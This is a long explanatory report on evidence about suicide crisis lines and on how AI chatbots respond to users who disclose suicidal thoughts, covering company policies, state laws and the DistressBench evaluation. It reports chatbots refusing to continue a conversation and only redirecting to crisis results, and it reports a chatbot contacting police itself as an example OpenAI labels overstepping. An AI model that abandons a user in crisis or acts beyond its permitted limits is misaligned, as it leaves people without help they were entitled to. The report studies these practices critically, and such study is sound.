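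An effect of that size is believable, but the evidence for it is weak. States that spend more on 988 may also spend more on other care. Zhu found that funding was also associated with fewer overdose deaths, and interprets this as a further benefit of the crisis lines, but health services in those states could equally have been improving in general. The CDC also withholds very small counts of deaths for privacy, and Zhu replaced the missing counts with zeros, though the thesis includes a check on this.

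*Design considerations for developing measures of policy implementation in quantitative evaluations* describes a study that should provide more evidence. The researchers plan to compare suicide deaths, attempts and emergency visits in states with and without a phone-bill fee that funds 988. They will first interview people who run the crisis centers to find out what the money changed.

### Deaths among callers

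Researchers can also link a crisis line's records to death records and count how many callers later die by suicide. These studies avoid the low response rates of follow-up interviews, but their results are easy to misread.

Suppose 100,000 people are so distressed that 300 of them would die by suicide within a year. They all call a crisis line, which prevents a third of these deaths. The other 200 still die, a rate about 14 times that of the general population. Comparing callers with the public would make calling look dangerous, even though it saved 100 lives.

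In *Suicide mortality and related behavior following calls to the Veterans Crisis Line*, Hannemann, Katz and colleagues followed 158,927 patients of the veterans' health system for a year after a first call between 2010 and 2015. They examined how the risk of suicide and suicidal behavior varied with the patient's age, sex and recent mental health care, the time and outcome of the call, and the responder's judgment of the caller's risk. The study can help the line recognize which callers need the most follow-up, but it can't show how the calls affected them, because everyone in the study had called. It also leaves out callers who didn't give enough information to be identified.

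Many veterans who call a crisis line have recently been in treatment. Public Health Post's *Answering the Call* reports that roughly 60% of callers in another analysis had at least one treatment contact in the month before they phoned. Contact with behavioral health services rose from 43% of callers in the month before the call to nearly 80% in the month after, with the largest increases among callers in the most serious condition. People in crisis often seek care whether or not they phone a line, so the call may not explain all of the increase.

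Adjusting for age, diagnoses and past care makes callers and non-callers more comparable, but medical records don't show how desperate someone felt at the time. It would be fairer to compare people who phoned when a center had enough counselors with people who phoned on the same weekday, at the same hour, in a week when it happened to be short-staffed. Researchers would have to include everyone who phoned, even those who hung up before anyone answered, and most crisis lines don't know who those callers were.

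## Can a referral or an emergency dispatch do harm?

Referrals and emergency dispatches can both do harm, but nobody knows how often. Sending emergency services to someone who has not agreed to it can save a life or traumatize the person, and hardly anyone has studied what happens afterwards. The strongest evidence of harm comes from a trial of a much milder practice, inviting patients to learn coping skills online. Among nearly 19,000 patients, those who got the invitations harmed themselves more often than those the researchers did not contact.

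### When counselors must send help

Under the 988 Lifeline's policy, sending emergency services without consent is a last resort, but counselors must do it once they reach that point. Every center in the network is contractually required to do this, according to *The Problem With 988* (Leigh, Latty and colleagues, 2024), a report that argues against dispatch without consent.

Under the 988 Lifeline's guide, counselors may judge risk to be imminent when a person states a desire and intent to die and is capable of acting on it. Someone else's report of such a statement can be enough. A counselor might therefore send an ambulance to someone without ever speaking to them, although centers must try to reach the person directly. After any dispatch, the center must confirm that responders made contact, and a supervisor must review whether a less invasive step could have worked.

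Drapeau gives dispatch figures for three sets of centers, which may partly overlap:

| Centers and period | Calls answered | Emergency services sent | Recorded as without consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local centers, fiscal years 2020 to 2023 | 1,968,317 | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| National backup centers, June 2019 to September 2023 | 1,155,584 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| 163 centers, April to September 2021 | 557,567 | 1.6% | 0.7% |

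The line now answers roughly four million calls a year, so even the small shares in the first row would mean about 80,000 dispatches a year, including some 33,000 without consent.

The risk also depends on who calls. When someone else called about a person at imminent risk, the 163 centers sent emergency services in 48% of cases, more often without consent than with it. The risk may also depend on which center answers. Among four centers that shared data for 2007, one sent emergency services on 0.5% of calls and another on 8.5%. Their callers may have differed, and the centers may also have understood "imminent" differently. One critic quoted by Drapeau says the word implies certainty where there is none.

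### What happens after a dispatch

There are no good figures on how many of these people are taken to a hospital against their will, are injured, die, or avoid crisis lines afterwards. Gould and colleagues' interviews from 2020 and 2021, the best recent source on suicidal callers, did not include callers who needed emergency services. A presentation on the National Academies website listed evaluations still to be done, including what happens to people after a dispatch and whether outcomes differ by race and gender.

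Leigh and colleagues asked the federal government, two state health departments and several hotlines for data, mostly without success. They write that 988 has never published the number of dispatches without consent. Drapeau's paper of the same year gives counts for some centers but does not cover outcomes.

It is also unclear how often the police come, because the network counts police officers, firefighters and ambulance crews together as first responders. Most centers request them through 911. CBS News reports that counselors can't see a caller's exact location. In about one in seven dispatches at the local centers in the table, responders didn't find the person.

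Fear of a dispatch is much more common than an actual dispatch. Drapeau describes a 2023 poll of 5,052 US adults in which 41% were concerned that using 988 would bring the police, 40% that they would have to go to a hospital, and 23% that they might end up in jail. CBS News puts the share worried about police or hospitals at around one in five, so the figure may depend on which answers count as worry. People who report these concerns might still call in a crisis.

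### The dispute over consent

Leigh and colleagues want crisis lines to stop all dispatches without consent. Their report draws on 210 survey responses and 26 interviews with people who had lived through mental health crises. They describe forced hospitalization, police violence and lasting psychological harm after such dispatches, and argue that Black, LGBTQ+, disabled and poor people face the greatest danger. They also object that 988 advertises itself as confidential without warning people that responders may arrive uninvited. Trans Lifeline, a hotline that does not send emergency services without consent, helped fund the report.

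A sample like this can show that serious harm happens, but not how often. People with a bad experience have more reason to take part, and the report's funders and writers had a clear position. Nobody has compared these accounts with those of people who did not want a dispatch at the time but are now glad it happened.

Some counselors share the objections. In *The 2023 CrisisCrowd Crisis Counselor Survey* (Fichter, 2024), 47 counselors from 20 US centers described their work. Some thought their center called the police too readily, and one said staff often did so for their own comfort. Counselors at seven 988 centers said they tell callers in all or many cases when responders are coming without their consent, while counselors at three said they don't always do so. One counselor reported that a caller who had not been told died by suicide when the responders arrived. This is a single unverified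 account, but sending responders without telling the caller carries an obvious risk of this kind. In a newer training, the network asks counselors to tell callers in most cases, unless they think this would raise the risk.

The main argument for keeping dispatch is that most suicidal people are ambivalent about dying. Vibrant Emotional Health's *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of intervention* (2022) makes this argument but concedes that involuntary hospitalization has an impact and that a police response is of "questionable efficacy" in preventing suicide. Doing nothing also carries risk. In the calls that Mishara's team monitored in 2003 and 2004, 33 people had an attempt in progress. Eight changed their minds, but centers sent emergency services to only six, and in ten cases the helper started no rescue. In response, the network wrote its rules on imminent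 risk.

The argument is strongest when an attempt is already under way, because the person may need a doctor within minutes and may soon be unable to consent. In many dispatches, no attempt is under way. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016), in *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, examined 491 imminent-risk calls to eight centers. The percentages Drapeau reports imply that counselors sent emergency services without the caller's collaboration on about 121 of these calls, and that an attempt was in progress on about 47 of those 121. On the other 74 or so, the counselor was acting on a prediction. Such predictions are unreliable, and a wrong one sends the police to someone who would have been safe without them.

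We don't know how many people dispatch saves, or how many die because fear of it kept them from calling. Suppose that 33,000 dispatches without consent a year save one person in a hundred, or 330 people. Suppose also that a conversation would save a quarter of the callers who would otherwise die by suicide. Fear of dispatch would then cause as many deaths as dispatch prevents if it kept 1,320 such people from calling, which is less than 3% of those who die by suicide each year. Supporters and critics of dispatch could therefore describe the cases they have seen accurately and still misjudge its overall effect.

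Both sides prefer mobile crisis teams, which bring mental health workers to the person. Under the policy, centers are told to look for such alternatives before they call 911. But one counselor told Fichter that the local team would not see anyone who was suicidal or in a private home. Other counselors said they could offer only resources that their center had vetted, none of them local. Mad in America, an outlet critical of psychiatry, quotes a former crisis line director who saw little practical change when the network dropped the term "active rescue" in 2022.

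### Contacts that fail

A referral can also fail because no one who can help answers. In early 2019, at least 21 states and four territories answered fewer than 70% of their Lifeline calls in state, according to Drapeau, although backup centers took many of the rest. Funding and staffing have since grown greatly, and callers now get through quickly, but people who text have at times had long waits.

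The network publishes how many contacts it receives and answers. It receives around 700,000 a month, so each percentage point left unanswered is about 7,000 contacts. But the answer rate is a poor measure of harm. Some people who hang up have misdialed or changed their minds, and some call back and get through. A hurried or careless conversation also counts as answered.

Giving someone a number that doesn't work where they live is a more avoidable failure. In the United States, 988 reaches the Lifeline, and in Canada it reaches a separate service, but it is no use to someone in Britain or India. How much harm a wrong number does can only be inferred, but someone who needed courage to dial once may not look for another number.

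People who do get through may get a poor response, as the monitoring studies found in the 2000s. Fichter's survey suggests some current reasons. Some counselors at 988 had to limit conversations to 15 minutes if a first-time caller had no immediate plan for suicide, while others had an hour or no limit. Among chat and text counselors, 84% at least sometimes dealt with more than one person in crisis at once. One counselor said that at their previous crisis line, a caller who was not safe died after being told that their time was up and that they should call back the next day.

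Fichter recruited counselors through social media and direct messages, so the survey can't show how common these practices are. But short limits are also worrying because, in the trial of ASIST training, callers improved more with trained counselors, who also kept them on the phone longer. A 15-minute limit may cut off the part of the conversation that helps.

### The offer that may have backfired

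The trial of online coping skills mentioned earlier is the best test of whether a low-intensity offer of help can do harm. Simon, Shortreed and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training*, enrolled adult outpatients at four US health systems between 2015 and 2018. All of them had reported on a routine PHQ-9 questionnaire that they had thoughts of death or self-harm on more than half of the previous 14 days.

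A computer randomly assigned 18,882 patients to one of three groups before anyone asked them to take part. Those assigned to usual care never heard from the researchers. The others got a message through their online patient portal that expressed concern and invited them to join a program, with a reminder after three days. Anyone who didn't respond got the invitation again after four and eight weeks.

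In one program, care management, staff regularly messaged patients to assess their suicide risk with the Columbia scale, recommended follow-up care, and told the patients' clinicians what they had recommended. The other program taught four skills from dialectical behavior therapy (DBT), an intensive treatment for people who repeatedly harm themselves. Patients watched videos on mindfulness, noticing their current emotion, acting against an unhelpful urge, and slow breathing, and a coach messaged them to encourage practice. Both programs lasted up to a year and were added to the patients' usual treatment.

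The researchers then searched medical and death records for each patient's first act of self-harm, fatal or not, over 18 months:

| | Usual care | Care management | Online skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients analyzed | 6,187 | 6,230 | 6,227 |
| Took up the program | n/a | 31% | 39% |
| Harmed themselves | 162 (3.1%) | 172 (3.3%) | 206 (3.9%) |
| Hazard ratio against usual care (97.5% interval) | n/a | 1.07 (0.84 to 1.37) | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.64) |

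The hazard ratio compares how quickly first events occurred in two groups. The intervals are 97.5% instead of the usual 95% because the researchers made two comparisons with usual care. The abstract also gives 3.27% for usual care, which appears to be a mistake because *Two Low-Intensity Outreach Programs Fail to Reduce Self-Harm Risk, Study Finds* (Psychiatric News Alert, 2022) gives 3.10%.

Care management made no clear difference. Among people offered the skills program, the rate of self-harm was 29% higher than under usual care, or about one more person harming themselves for every 120 offered it. The confidence interval only just excludes no effect, so the true increase could be tiny or more than twice the estimate. In all, 45 of the 540 first self-harm events were fatal.

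### Why might an offer of skills raise self-harm?

The result may well be due to chance, because results this close to the threshold for statistical significance often shrink in repeat studies. Two secondary analyses pointed in the same direction, but neither was statistically significant. The hazard ratio was 1.34 for self-harm that led to a hospital stay or death (0.94 to 1.91), and 1.17 when the researchers also counted injuries and poisonings that might have been self-harm (0.97 to 1.41).

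The records may also have captured a larger share of the self-harm in the skills group. Simon and Shortreed (2021) point out in *Population-based outreach to prevent suicidal behavior among outpatients reporting frequent suicidal ideation* that patients who had been in contact with the program might be more willing to seek care after harming themselves, or to say that an injury was deliberate. The smaller ratio under the broader definition fits this explanation, but the larger one for severe self-harm does not, since people have less choice about going to a hospital with a severe injury. The explanation also fits poorly with the results for care management, which involved more lasting contact than the skills program but hardly any rise in recorded self-harm.

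Simon and colleagues, quoted in The Mental Elf's *Low intensity treatments for self-harm or suicidal behaviour*, suggest that some people "may have been dissatisfied with these limited interventions and become more discouraged". According to the Duke Clinical Research Institute, patients who began either program and stopped within three months had the highest risk of self-harm, and those who declined the offer had the lowest.

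That pattern alone proves little, because patients were not randomly assigned to drop out. Someone in crisis may both abandon an online course and harm themselves. But about 26% of the skills group started the program and quit within three months, compared with 5% of the care management group. If discouragement in these patients explains all the excess self-harm in the skills group, it roughly doubled their risk, adding about three percentage points. That would be a large effect for a few videos and messages, so discouragement is more likely to be part of the explanation than all of it.

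In *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory, 2022), Simon points to the lack of "real-time feedback". Staff could not see how a patient took a message, so they might keep writing to someone who found it unhelpful. A friend in Ana's position would notice if her suggestion hurt Sam and could say something else.

The Mental Elf criticizes the researchers for taking four skills out of a treatment that normally includes individual and group therapy, and offering them without in-person meetings. This could easily explain why the program didn't help, but not why it would do harm. Patients in the skills group also didn't give up other treatment in exchange, since all three groups used outside mental health services about equally. In a *JAMA* editorial quoted by Psychiatric News Alert, Stanley and Dixon argue that the problem may have been how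 the programs were delivered rather than the therapies behind them.

The trial does not show that giving someone a crisis line's number is dangerous, because patients got repeated invitations to a self-help course, not a way to reach a person during a crisis. All of them had access to specialist mental health care, as SPRC's *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention* notes, so the offer might affect people with no other help differently. Impersonal messages are not always harmful. In the Sydney trial, patients who got nine automated texts had fewer repeat hospital visits for self-harm.

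The green card trial raised the possibility that offering help is more harmful to people with a history of self-harm. Simon and Shortreed's preliminary results are slightly in that direction. The hazard ratio for the skills program was 1.29 times as high in patients with past self-harm as in others, but the interval (0.80 to 2.10) is too wide to support a conclusion.

### When a referral feels like a dismissal

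Someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts may take "call this number" to mean "don't tell me". Many accounts by people who have sought help fit this worry, although they seldom concern the referral alone. Leigh and colleagues' report includes the quotation "I need genuine human connection. I need validation." A counselor in Fichter's survey said that texters complain of talking to a bot when staff follow their training too closely. On Koko, the most common reason people gave for not using a crisis service was that they just wanted to chat, so a list of numbers isn't what they asked for.

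The next service may also turn the person away. A Mental Elf article cites research in which people who had harmed themselves met long waits, discrimination or exclusion when they asked for help. In the same article, Millie Witcher, a trainee psychologist with a history of self-harm, writes that services seem to look for the quickest and cheapest way to stop someone self-harming, instead of asking what makes the person feel this way. Saltz and Leibowicz suggest that a chatbot may also do harm by cutting off a conversation in a crisis.

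Such accounts are good evidence of how a dismissal feels and what people take it to mean, but weak evidence of how many referrals feel that way, because people who felt rejected have more to say than people who just saved the number. They also can't show whether feeling rejected leads to self-harm, because a person who already feels like a burden may see rejection in a kind referral and may also be at higher risk whatever anyone says.

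The interviews by Gould and colleagues give some idea of the average effect of a referral. Callers who were referred to mental health care answered much like the others, but the results are compatible with a moderate effect in either direction (the odds ratio for saying that the call had helped a lot had a 95% interval of 0.67 to 1.70). Counselors also chose whom to refer, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The referred callers had also talked with counselors they rated as good listeners. A referral may feel very different when it replaces such a conversation.

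## What do developers and laws tell chatbots to do after a disclosure?

Most rules that developers and lawmakers have written for chatbots concern referral. The chatbot should recognize when a user discloses suicidal thoughts and point the user to a crisis line. OpenAI also wants ChatGPT to keep talking with the user, and it can alert someone the user has chosen in advance. But OpenAI's detailed 2025 rules do not tell ChatGPT to ask directly about suicide, and the laws of California and New York do not require companies to find out whether a user got help.

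### How many people tell ChatGPT

About 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so this would be about 1.2 million people. By September 2026 it had more than a billion, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the share has stayed the same, at least 1.5 million people now have such conversations each week.

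OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. This is smaller than the share of users, even though the category is broader, because someone who discloses suicidal thoughts in one message may send dozens of others about unrelated topics.

OpenAI calls these figures initial estimates that may change materially. As with screening, a small error rate can distort them badly. Suppose 0.05% of users were suicidal, and the detection system caught all of them but also wrongly flagged one in a thousand other users. It would flag about 0.15% of users, three times the true share. A system with no false alarms that missed two-thirds of suicidal users would flag only a third of the true share. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases.

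The weekly figure also leaves out many people with milder or hidden suicidal thoughts. It may exclude a user who wishes to be dead but has no plan, and it excludes anyone who never mentions such thoughts. Multiplying it by 52 would not give a yearly total, because some people will disclose in many different weeks.

More suicidal people may well use ChatGPT in a week than contact 988 in a month. The 988 line receives about 700,000 contacts a month, but it serves only one country.

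### OpenAI's rules for the conversation

The most detailed public rules are in the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how it wants its models to behave. The October 27, 2025 version has two rules that apply to a disclosure (OpenAI, 2025).

Suppose Sam had told ChatGPT instead of Ana that everyone would get on fine without him. The first rule covers such hints, and one of its examples is very close to Sam's remark. ChatGPT should respond as supportively as if he had mentioned suicide, tell him that he is not alone and that people and resources can help, and urge him to seek immediate help if he is in imminent danger. This rule has "root" authority, so neither users nor the companies that build on OpenAI's models can switch it off.

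The second rule covers conversations about a person's mental health. ChatGPT should acknowledge the person's feelings, help them feel heard, explore what they are experiencing and, when appropriate, give crisis resources for their location. It should not diagnose them, offer unrealistic reassurance or pretend to know what they are going through, and it should "never change or quit the conversation".

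This rule has only "user" authority, which means that a user can explicitly override it (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). Users can therefore change how ChatGPT talks with them more easily than they can change its advice to seek help.

In OpenAI's example of a US user who says they might kill themselves, the recommended reply expresses sympathy, suggests talking to someone they trust, and gives the numbers for 988 and Crisis Text Line. OpenAI marks three other replies as violations: one only refers the user to a therapist and a crisis line, one insists on being positive, and one changes the subject.

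None of the model answers to suicidal users contains a direct question about suicide. In one example, a user in financial trouble asks where to buy something that could be used for self-harm. Ana would probably ask whether the person was thinking of suicide. ChatGPT's model answer instead expresses concern and says that *if* the user feels like harming themselves, they should contact a professional or a crisis line. This spares the user a direct question, but leaves it unclear whether they are thinking of suicide.

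A different part of the Model Spec bars ChatGPT from asking users to clarify their intent in order to decide whether to refuse a request. That rule is about illicit activity, so it does not forbid asking someone in distress a direct question, and OpenAI left open whether ChatGPT should ask one.

OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had replaced this version on October 29, 2026, with one organized around five values, including minimizing harm and acting with care. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, found the two versions similar in philosophy and in practice. A reversal on self-harm is therefore unlikely, but the 2025 wording is no longer in force and serves only as a guide to OpenAI's approach.

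Clinicians disagree about what a good reply looks like. More than 170 of them helped OpenAI by writing ideal responses, rating the models' replies or advising on the approach. When they judged whether a reply about suicide, mental health or emotional reliance was desirable, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for two people who each approved half the replies at random. Even so, any detailed rule will contradict some clinicians' judgment.

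### Getting the rules to work in ChatGPT

A model may not follow its written rules, so in 2025 OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI said these models apply its safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

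OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards could break down in long conversations and that its software sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations*, the company now trains ChatGPT to connect an ambiguous request with earlier signs of distress, then refuse the request, de-escalate and guide the user towards support. The link would be harder to make if Sam mentioned his despair on Monday and asked a seemingly innocent question in a new chat on Thursday. OpenAI has said it is researching how to carry safeguards from one conversation to the next.

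The company has also tried to give users a number that works where they live. ChatGPT has referred users to 988 in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom, and an international directory elsewhere. It now also offers local helplines that users can message with one click (OpenAI, *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*). These come through a partnership with ThroughLine, a company that maintains an international directory of helplines.

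### Banners and refusals at other companies

Saltz and Leibowicz compared the public policies of six AI companies in February 2026. Nearly all the companies provided crisis resources, but they differed on whether the chatbot should say anything else. The comparison lists filters, banners and hotline numbers, but no rule that a chatbot should ask directly about suicide.

Anthropic uses a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to look for signs of suicide or self-harm in conversations with its chatbot, Claude. When it finds them, a banner with crisis resources appears in addition to Claude's reply. Some Claude models can end a conversation with a persistently abusive user, but Anthropic has directed them not to do this when the user may be at imminent risk of self-harm.

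Like OpenAI's rules, Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, also says Claude should always refer people to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk, even if a company using Claude in its product has told it to stick to other subjects. Users who just want to vent can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help, but only if there are no signs of risk. This partly meets the wish of many Koko users just to chat.

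Google took a more restrictive approach with Gemini. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, if Google's system classified a message as highly likely to concern suicide or self-harm, Gemini redirected the user to crisis results without continuing the conversation. This is a refusal, in which a chatbot does not engage with the message and may give only a crisis number. OpenAI would count this as a violation.

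Meta's entry in the comparison covers Llama, a family of models that other companies can build into their own products. Meta supplies a safety model called Llama Guard that recognizes content about suicide and self-harm. Developers decide whether to use it, and whether to block a reply or show a banner. Two apps built on the same Llama model could therefore treat Sam's disclosure differently. In August 2025, Meta said it was training its own assistant not to discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers and to direct them to expert resources instead.

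Character.AI, a service on which users chat with invented characters, introduced a pop-up in 2024 that referred users to the national lifeline when they typed certain phrases about suicide or self-harm. In late 2025 it banned people under 18 from open-ended chats. The ban removes the risk that a character will reply badly to them, but a teenager who would have disclosed suicidal thoughts there has to find somewhere else to do so.

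| Company | How crisis resources appear | Does the conversation continue? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | In the reply, with one-click local helplines | Yes, under the 2025 rules |
| Anthropic (Claude) | In a banner, and in the reply if a life is at risk | Yes |
| Google (Gemini) | In place of a normal reply, as of February 2026 | No, if the system judged the risk highly likely |
| Meta (Llama) | Up to each developer | Up to each developer |
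| Character.AI | In a pop-up triggered by certain phrases | Adults only, since late 2025 |

The other two companies in the comparison were xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. xAI prohibited its chatbot, Grok, from promoting self-harm, but Grok reportedly gave crisis resources inconsistently. Saltz and Leibowicz found no public policy on the subject from DeepSeek.

### Who else finds out

Chatbot companies have been much more reluctant than crisis lines to involve anyone else. As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that reported self-harm cases to the police or connected users directly with a person who could help. They quote OpenAI's August 2025 statement that it might report an imminent threat to others but, to respect users' privacy, was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement.

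The 2025 Model Spec has a similar example in which a user reports that someone is lurking outside their home at night. ChatGPT should advise the user to call emergency services, and OpenAI labels a reply in which ChatGPT contacts the police itself as "overstepping".

OpenAI has since introduced a feature called Trusted Contact. An adult user can nominate another adult, such as a friend or relative, who has a week to accept the invitation. IT Brief UK describes what happens if OpenAI's software then detects a possible serious risk of self-harm:

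1. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, encourages the user to get in touch first, and suggests ways to start the conversation.
2. Trained reviewers assess the case.
3. If they consider the concern serious, the contact gets a message with limited information.

The message encourages the contact to check in with the user, according to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* says the company aims to complete the human review in under an hour. That is slow for an emergency, since 988 counselors try to find out within about five minutes whether a suicide attempt is under way. OpenAI says the feature is not an emergency service or a crisis response system.

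Trusted Contact avoids the main objection to active rescue, because users choose in advance who will be told and nobody sends the police. It also has some of the strengths of a warm handoff, since the user does not have to make the first call. But the contact may be asleep or may not know what to say. The feature does nothing for people who have not set it up, and the loneliest users may have nobody to choose. Some users who set it up may later hide their suicidal thoughts from ChatGPT to avoid worrying the person they chose.

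In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that let a parent link their account to their teenager's. If the software detects possible self-harm and reviewers see signs of acute distress, the company alerts the parent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that month that the company would try to reach the parents of a suicidal user under 18 and, if it could not, would contact the authorities in case of imminent harm. OpenAI has not said it will go this far for adults. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* says the chatbot should urge teenagers at imminent risk to contact emergency services or crisis resources.

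### California and New York

New York's law came into force first, on November 5, 2025. It applies to "AI companions", systems designed to simulate a sustained, human-like relationship with the user. Operators must have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal ideation or self-harm. When the system detects either, it must refer the user to a crisis service such as 988. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

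California's SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers "companion chatbots", which give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. The law exempts customer-service bots, some video-game characters and some voice assistants. The definition depends on what a system can do, not on how the company markets it, so it may well cover general assistants such as ChatGPT.

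Under SB 243, a company can offer a companion chatbot only if it has a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts, and the company must publish details of the protocol online. People who are injured because a company broke the law can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

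From July 1, 2027, companies must also report every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report must state how many crisis referral notices the company issued in the previous calendar year, how it detects and responds to suicidal ideation, and how it prohibits chatbot responses about suicidal ideation or actions. A cautious lawyer could read the last requirement as a reason to have the chatbot refuse to discuss suicide at all, even with someone who needs to talk about it.

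Another clause could have the opposite effect because it requires companies to measure suicidal ideation with evidence-based methods. The best-tested methods, such as the Columbia scale and the ASQ, involve asking people directly. But the law does not name a method, so a company could argue that a classifier checked by clinicians is good enough.

Moen (2026), in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, a page by the maker of a mental health app, writes that three states have legislated on how chatbots respond in a crisis and that two state laws, presumably these two, require a crisis protocol. Illinois has instead barred companies since August 2025 from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. That restriction does not specify what a general chatbot should do when someone discloses suicidal thoughts.

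### A duty to refer or a duty to help?

The duties in California and New York mostly end once the notice is on the user's screen:

| Duty | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Have a protocol for suicidal ideation | Yes | Yes |
| Refer the user to a crisis service | Yes | Yes |
| Publish the protocol | No | Yes |
| Report the number of referral notices | No | Yes, from July 2027 |
| Ask the user directly about suicide | No | No |
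| Connect the user with a person | No | No |
| Find out whether the user got help | No | No |

A notice is the only response New York's law specifies. But the law's requirement to "address" suicidal ideation is broad enough to include more, and a court might expect more of a company that only gave the notice.

California's reports will show little about how many people get help. If one company issued 100,000 notices and 5% led to contact with a crisis service, while another issued 20,000 and 40% did, the second company's notices would lead to 8,000 contacts and the first's to only 5,000. Yet the first would report five times as many notices. A company's count will also rise if its software becomes more sensitive, produces more false alarms, or issues notices to the same few users every night. At 1.5 million notices a week worldwide, one per user, the total would be 78 million a year, but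 it wouldn't show whether five million or fifty million people had received them.

Companies could report how many users press a helpline button, which would be more informative, but neither law requires this. The count would still overstate how many users get help, because some will leave before they talk to anyone.

China has considered a much stronger duty. Saltz and Leibowicz mention its proposed rules on self-harm and young people. Under the draft the government published in December 2025, if a user talked explicitly of suicide to a human-like chatbot, a human would have to take over the conversation and the company would have to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. This would come much closer to ensuring that somebody helps, but it would require a very large staff. If OpenAI had to do this for 1.5 million ChatGPT users a week, and each conversation took half an hour, it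 would need 750,000 hours of work a week, or nearly 19,000 people working full time.

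## What do chatbots do in tests?

Most chatbots now detect when a user is suicidal, respond warmly and avoid harmful content. But they often leave out steps that clinicians consider necessary, and in many tests they did not ask directly about suicidal thoughts. Most of the users in these tests are invented, and nobody has measured whether a high-scoring reply helps a real person.

### How DistressBench scores a reply

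The most detailed recent test is *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. *DistressBench* tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's messages. The user sends one message in 299 of the conversations and three in nearly all the others. The messages are fixed, so they don't change with the model's replies.

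For each conversation, clinicians also set criteria for a good final reply, about ten on average, and gave each a weight from 1 to 20. A language model drafted most of the criteria from the clinicians' notes, but the clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafts and added many criteria of their own. Three language models then judged whether each reply met each criterion, and the majority decided. The score is

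score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

Suppose a clinician wrote four criteria for grading replies to Sam's remark that everyone would get on fine without him: recognize that he may be suicidal (20 points), name a crisis line (15), help him calm down (10), and avoid lecturing him (5). A reply that did everything except help him calm down would earn 40 of 50 points, or 80%.

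Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest, with 88.4%. The median model scored 71.4%, and Llama 4 Maverick came last with 41.2%. Clinicians' reference replies scored 98.7%, which shows that a reply can meet nearly all the criteria at once. It doesn't show how well a clinician would do in a live chat, because the clinicians could see the criteria as they wrote, and they wrote most of the replies by editing a model's draft. The best model met every criterion in 40.4% of conversations, and the median model in 2.3%.

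| What the criteria cover | Median model | Best model on this point |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding moralizing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognizing the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Practical resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Models do well when they only have to avoid doing something, and worse when they have to act. The low figure for disclaimers is partly due to the test's design. The model that drafted the criteria worked from a fixed list of topics, so every conversation got a disclaimer criterion whether or not a clinician would have included one.

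Long replies have an advantage because they have more chances to meet a criterion. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote the longest, with a median of 747 words, compared with 320 across all models. When Rein and colleagues adjusted for length, it fell from first place to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, since a safety plan takes space, but Sam might not read 747 words on a bad night. Meta, which makes the Muse models, bought a large stake in Scale AI in 2025, but it also makes the Llama model that came last, and a separate panel of judges produced almost the same ranking.

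Models met about the same share of the criteria however urgent the situation was. The average score was 70.0% when the user was planning to harm themselves and 71.9% when the user was already acting on it.

### What the 35% figure means

In 36,337 conversations, the model's reply met every criterion for recognizing the crisis. In 12,824 of these (35.3%), the reply failed at least one criterion about resources, meaning it missed at least one resource action that the clinician had specified. If the clinician wanted Sam to get the 988 number and a suggestion to tell a friend, a reply with only the number would still count as a miss.

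Rein and colleagues examined a random sample of 200 of these misses. Only 18% offered no route to human help in the final reply, and 5.5% offered none anywhere in the conversation. Most of the others either named a crisis line or emergency service but left out something else, or gave generic advice.

Among conversations in which the model recognized the crisis, about 6.4% (35.3% × 18%) had no route to help in the final reply, and about 2% had none at any point. A headline saying that a third of replies gave no referral would therefore be wrong. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on research showing that chatbots "frequently fail to refer users to resources", but that would be too strong a summary of DistressBench.

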